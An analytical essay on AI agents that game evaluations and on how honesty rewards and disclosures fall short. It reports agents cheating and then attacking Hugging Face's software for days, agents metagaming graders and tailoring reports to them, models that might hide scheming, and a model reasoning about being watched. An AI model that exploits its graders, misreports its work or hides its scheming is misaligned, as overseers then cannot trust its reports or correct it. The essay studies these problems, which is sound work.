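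The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort on it. OpenAI describes such tasks as difficult and "without a safe exit".

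AI agents seem to be generally bad at knowing when to stop. Gomez cites work by Luo and colleagues in which 13 models faced tasks they couldn't resolve, and most recognised fewer than half of the cases where they should have stopped. Gomez's own reporting tool gave agents a way to exit a task and required no training.

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders in training that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when it needs to. The approach is similar to Dearnaley's idea of rewarding models for reporting flawed tasks, but it also covers sound tasks that are too hard.

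The reward for stopping is difficult to set. If a solution earns 1 and stopping always earns 0.3, an agent does best to give up on every task it has less than a 30% chance of solving. The developer could instead reward stopping only on broken tasks, but it would then have to know which tasks are broken. That is easy for tasks it broke on purpose, but a task that no model has solved may be impossible or just very hard.

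An agent could also be honestly mistaken. It might report an 80% chance that a task is broken, and a stronger model might solve the task a month later. A proper scoring rule could reward the agent based on its stated probability once somebody establishes whether the task was broken, without treating one wrong report as a lie. This would be closer to a separate honesty reward than a grader that rewards stopping, because the agent would receive as much for accurately reporting that a task was sound.

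### Reasoning about what the grader wants

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident obtained the correct answer by cheating, then read a public paper and code describing the evaluation. They concluded that the grader would also check whether they had exploited the intended weakness in the software, so many of them kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra work couldn't have raised their scores.

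OpenAI calls this metagaming, where a model reasons explicitly about how its training or evaluation works to get more reward. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had published a study of such reasoning with OpenAI in March 2026, months before the incident. The concern for an honesty reward is that a model writing a report may reason about what the grader will accept instead of what happened. Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator does the same, although it needn't spell out its reasoning.

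The incident shows a complication that their theorems leave out. A robustly capable AI predicts its evaluator as well as anyone could, but these agents predicted theirs badly. Even if an overseer scores confessions only for accuracy and never deducts anything for what they admit, a model that has read about other companies retraining models that cheat might misreport by keeping quiet, because it mistakenly expects to be penalized for confessing.

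Training can correct such a mistake, since it reinforces whatever the real grader rewards, but an evaluation or a real job gives no such feedback. Keeping the grader's details secret might not help, because the agents relied on public documents about a different version instead. Describing an honesty grader accurately to the model would probably be better, if the grader has no predictable mistakes for the model to exploit.

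Reasoning about observers can also lead a model to behave well. thezvi quotes Gemini 4 Argon deciding against hijacking a compiler because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but the stated reason might not apply if the model thought nobody was watching. Dragan and Popa also report that Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

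For now, developers can often see this kind of thinking in the written reasoning, so they can check whether a model based an honest report on what it remembered doing or on a guess about what would score well. If they penalised the guessing, they would risk repeating Google's accident, and the model might stop mentioning the grader but still tailor its reports to it. OpenAI raised a similar difficulty in 2025, in earlier work with Apollo on models that secretly pursue their own aims. Training against such scheming may remove it or teach the model to hide it better, and either could improve the model's test score.

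### What outsiders can learn from disclosures

A company's account of a failure is good evidence that the failure can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because a company counts only the failures it notices. OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning weren't running on the evaluation that led to the intrusion. When the company later searched its training records, it first improved the monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour already known from the incident, so the search may have missed other kinds. What one team notices can also fail to reach others in the company. In late May, one team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know the board existed.

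Companies also choose what to publish. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had targeted a German wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had regarded the wiki activity as another instance of a problem already documented in its research. OpenAI said it was changing its approach to disclosure because misalignment had begun to affect the real world in new ways.

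When an AI company reports failures in its own models, the public is in much the same position as an overseer reading an AI's report. The company knows more than its readers and has a stake in how they react. If readers treat the company that discloses the most failures as the least safe, they give every company a reason to disclose less.

Causes are even harder to establish. Google's explanation is more convincing than most because it could compare its accident with a similar run in which the grader didn't see the reasoning. OpenAI's figure of 93% shows that the message board was mainly about unsolved tasks, but agents that solve a task quickly also have less time and less reason to ask others for help. To measure how much a safe exit matters, OpenAI would have to give one to some agents and compare them with agents that had none on the same tasks.

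Outside reviewers can correct some of these problems if they see what the company withholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed withheld material several times. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR stated that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those noted in the text. Readers can't check this statement, but METR has less to gain from a favourable account than the companies do.

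In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's latest risk report, in which Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some of its doubts came from examples that the public version omitted, which made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.
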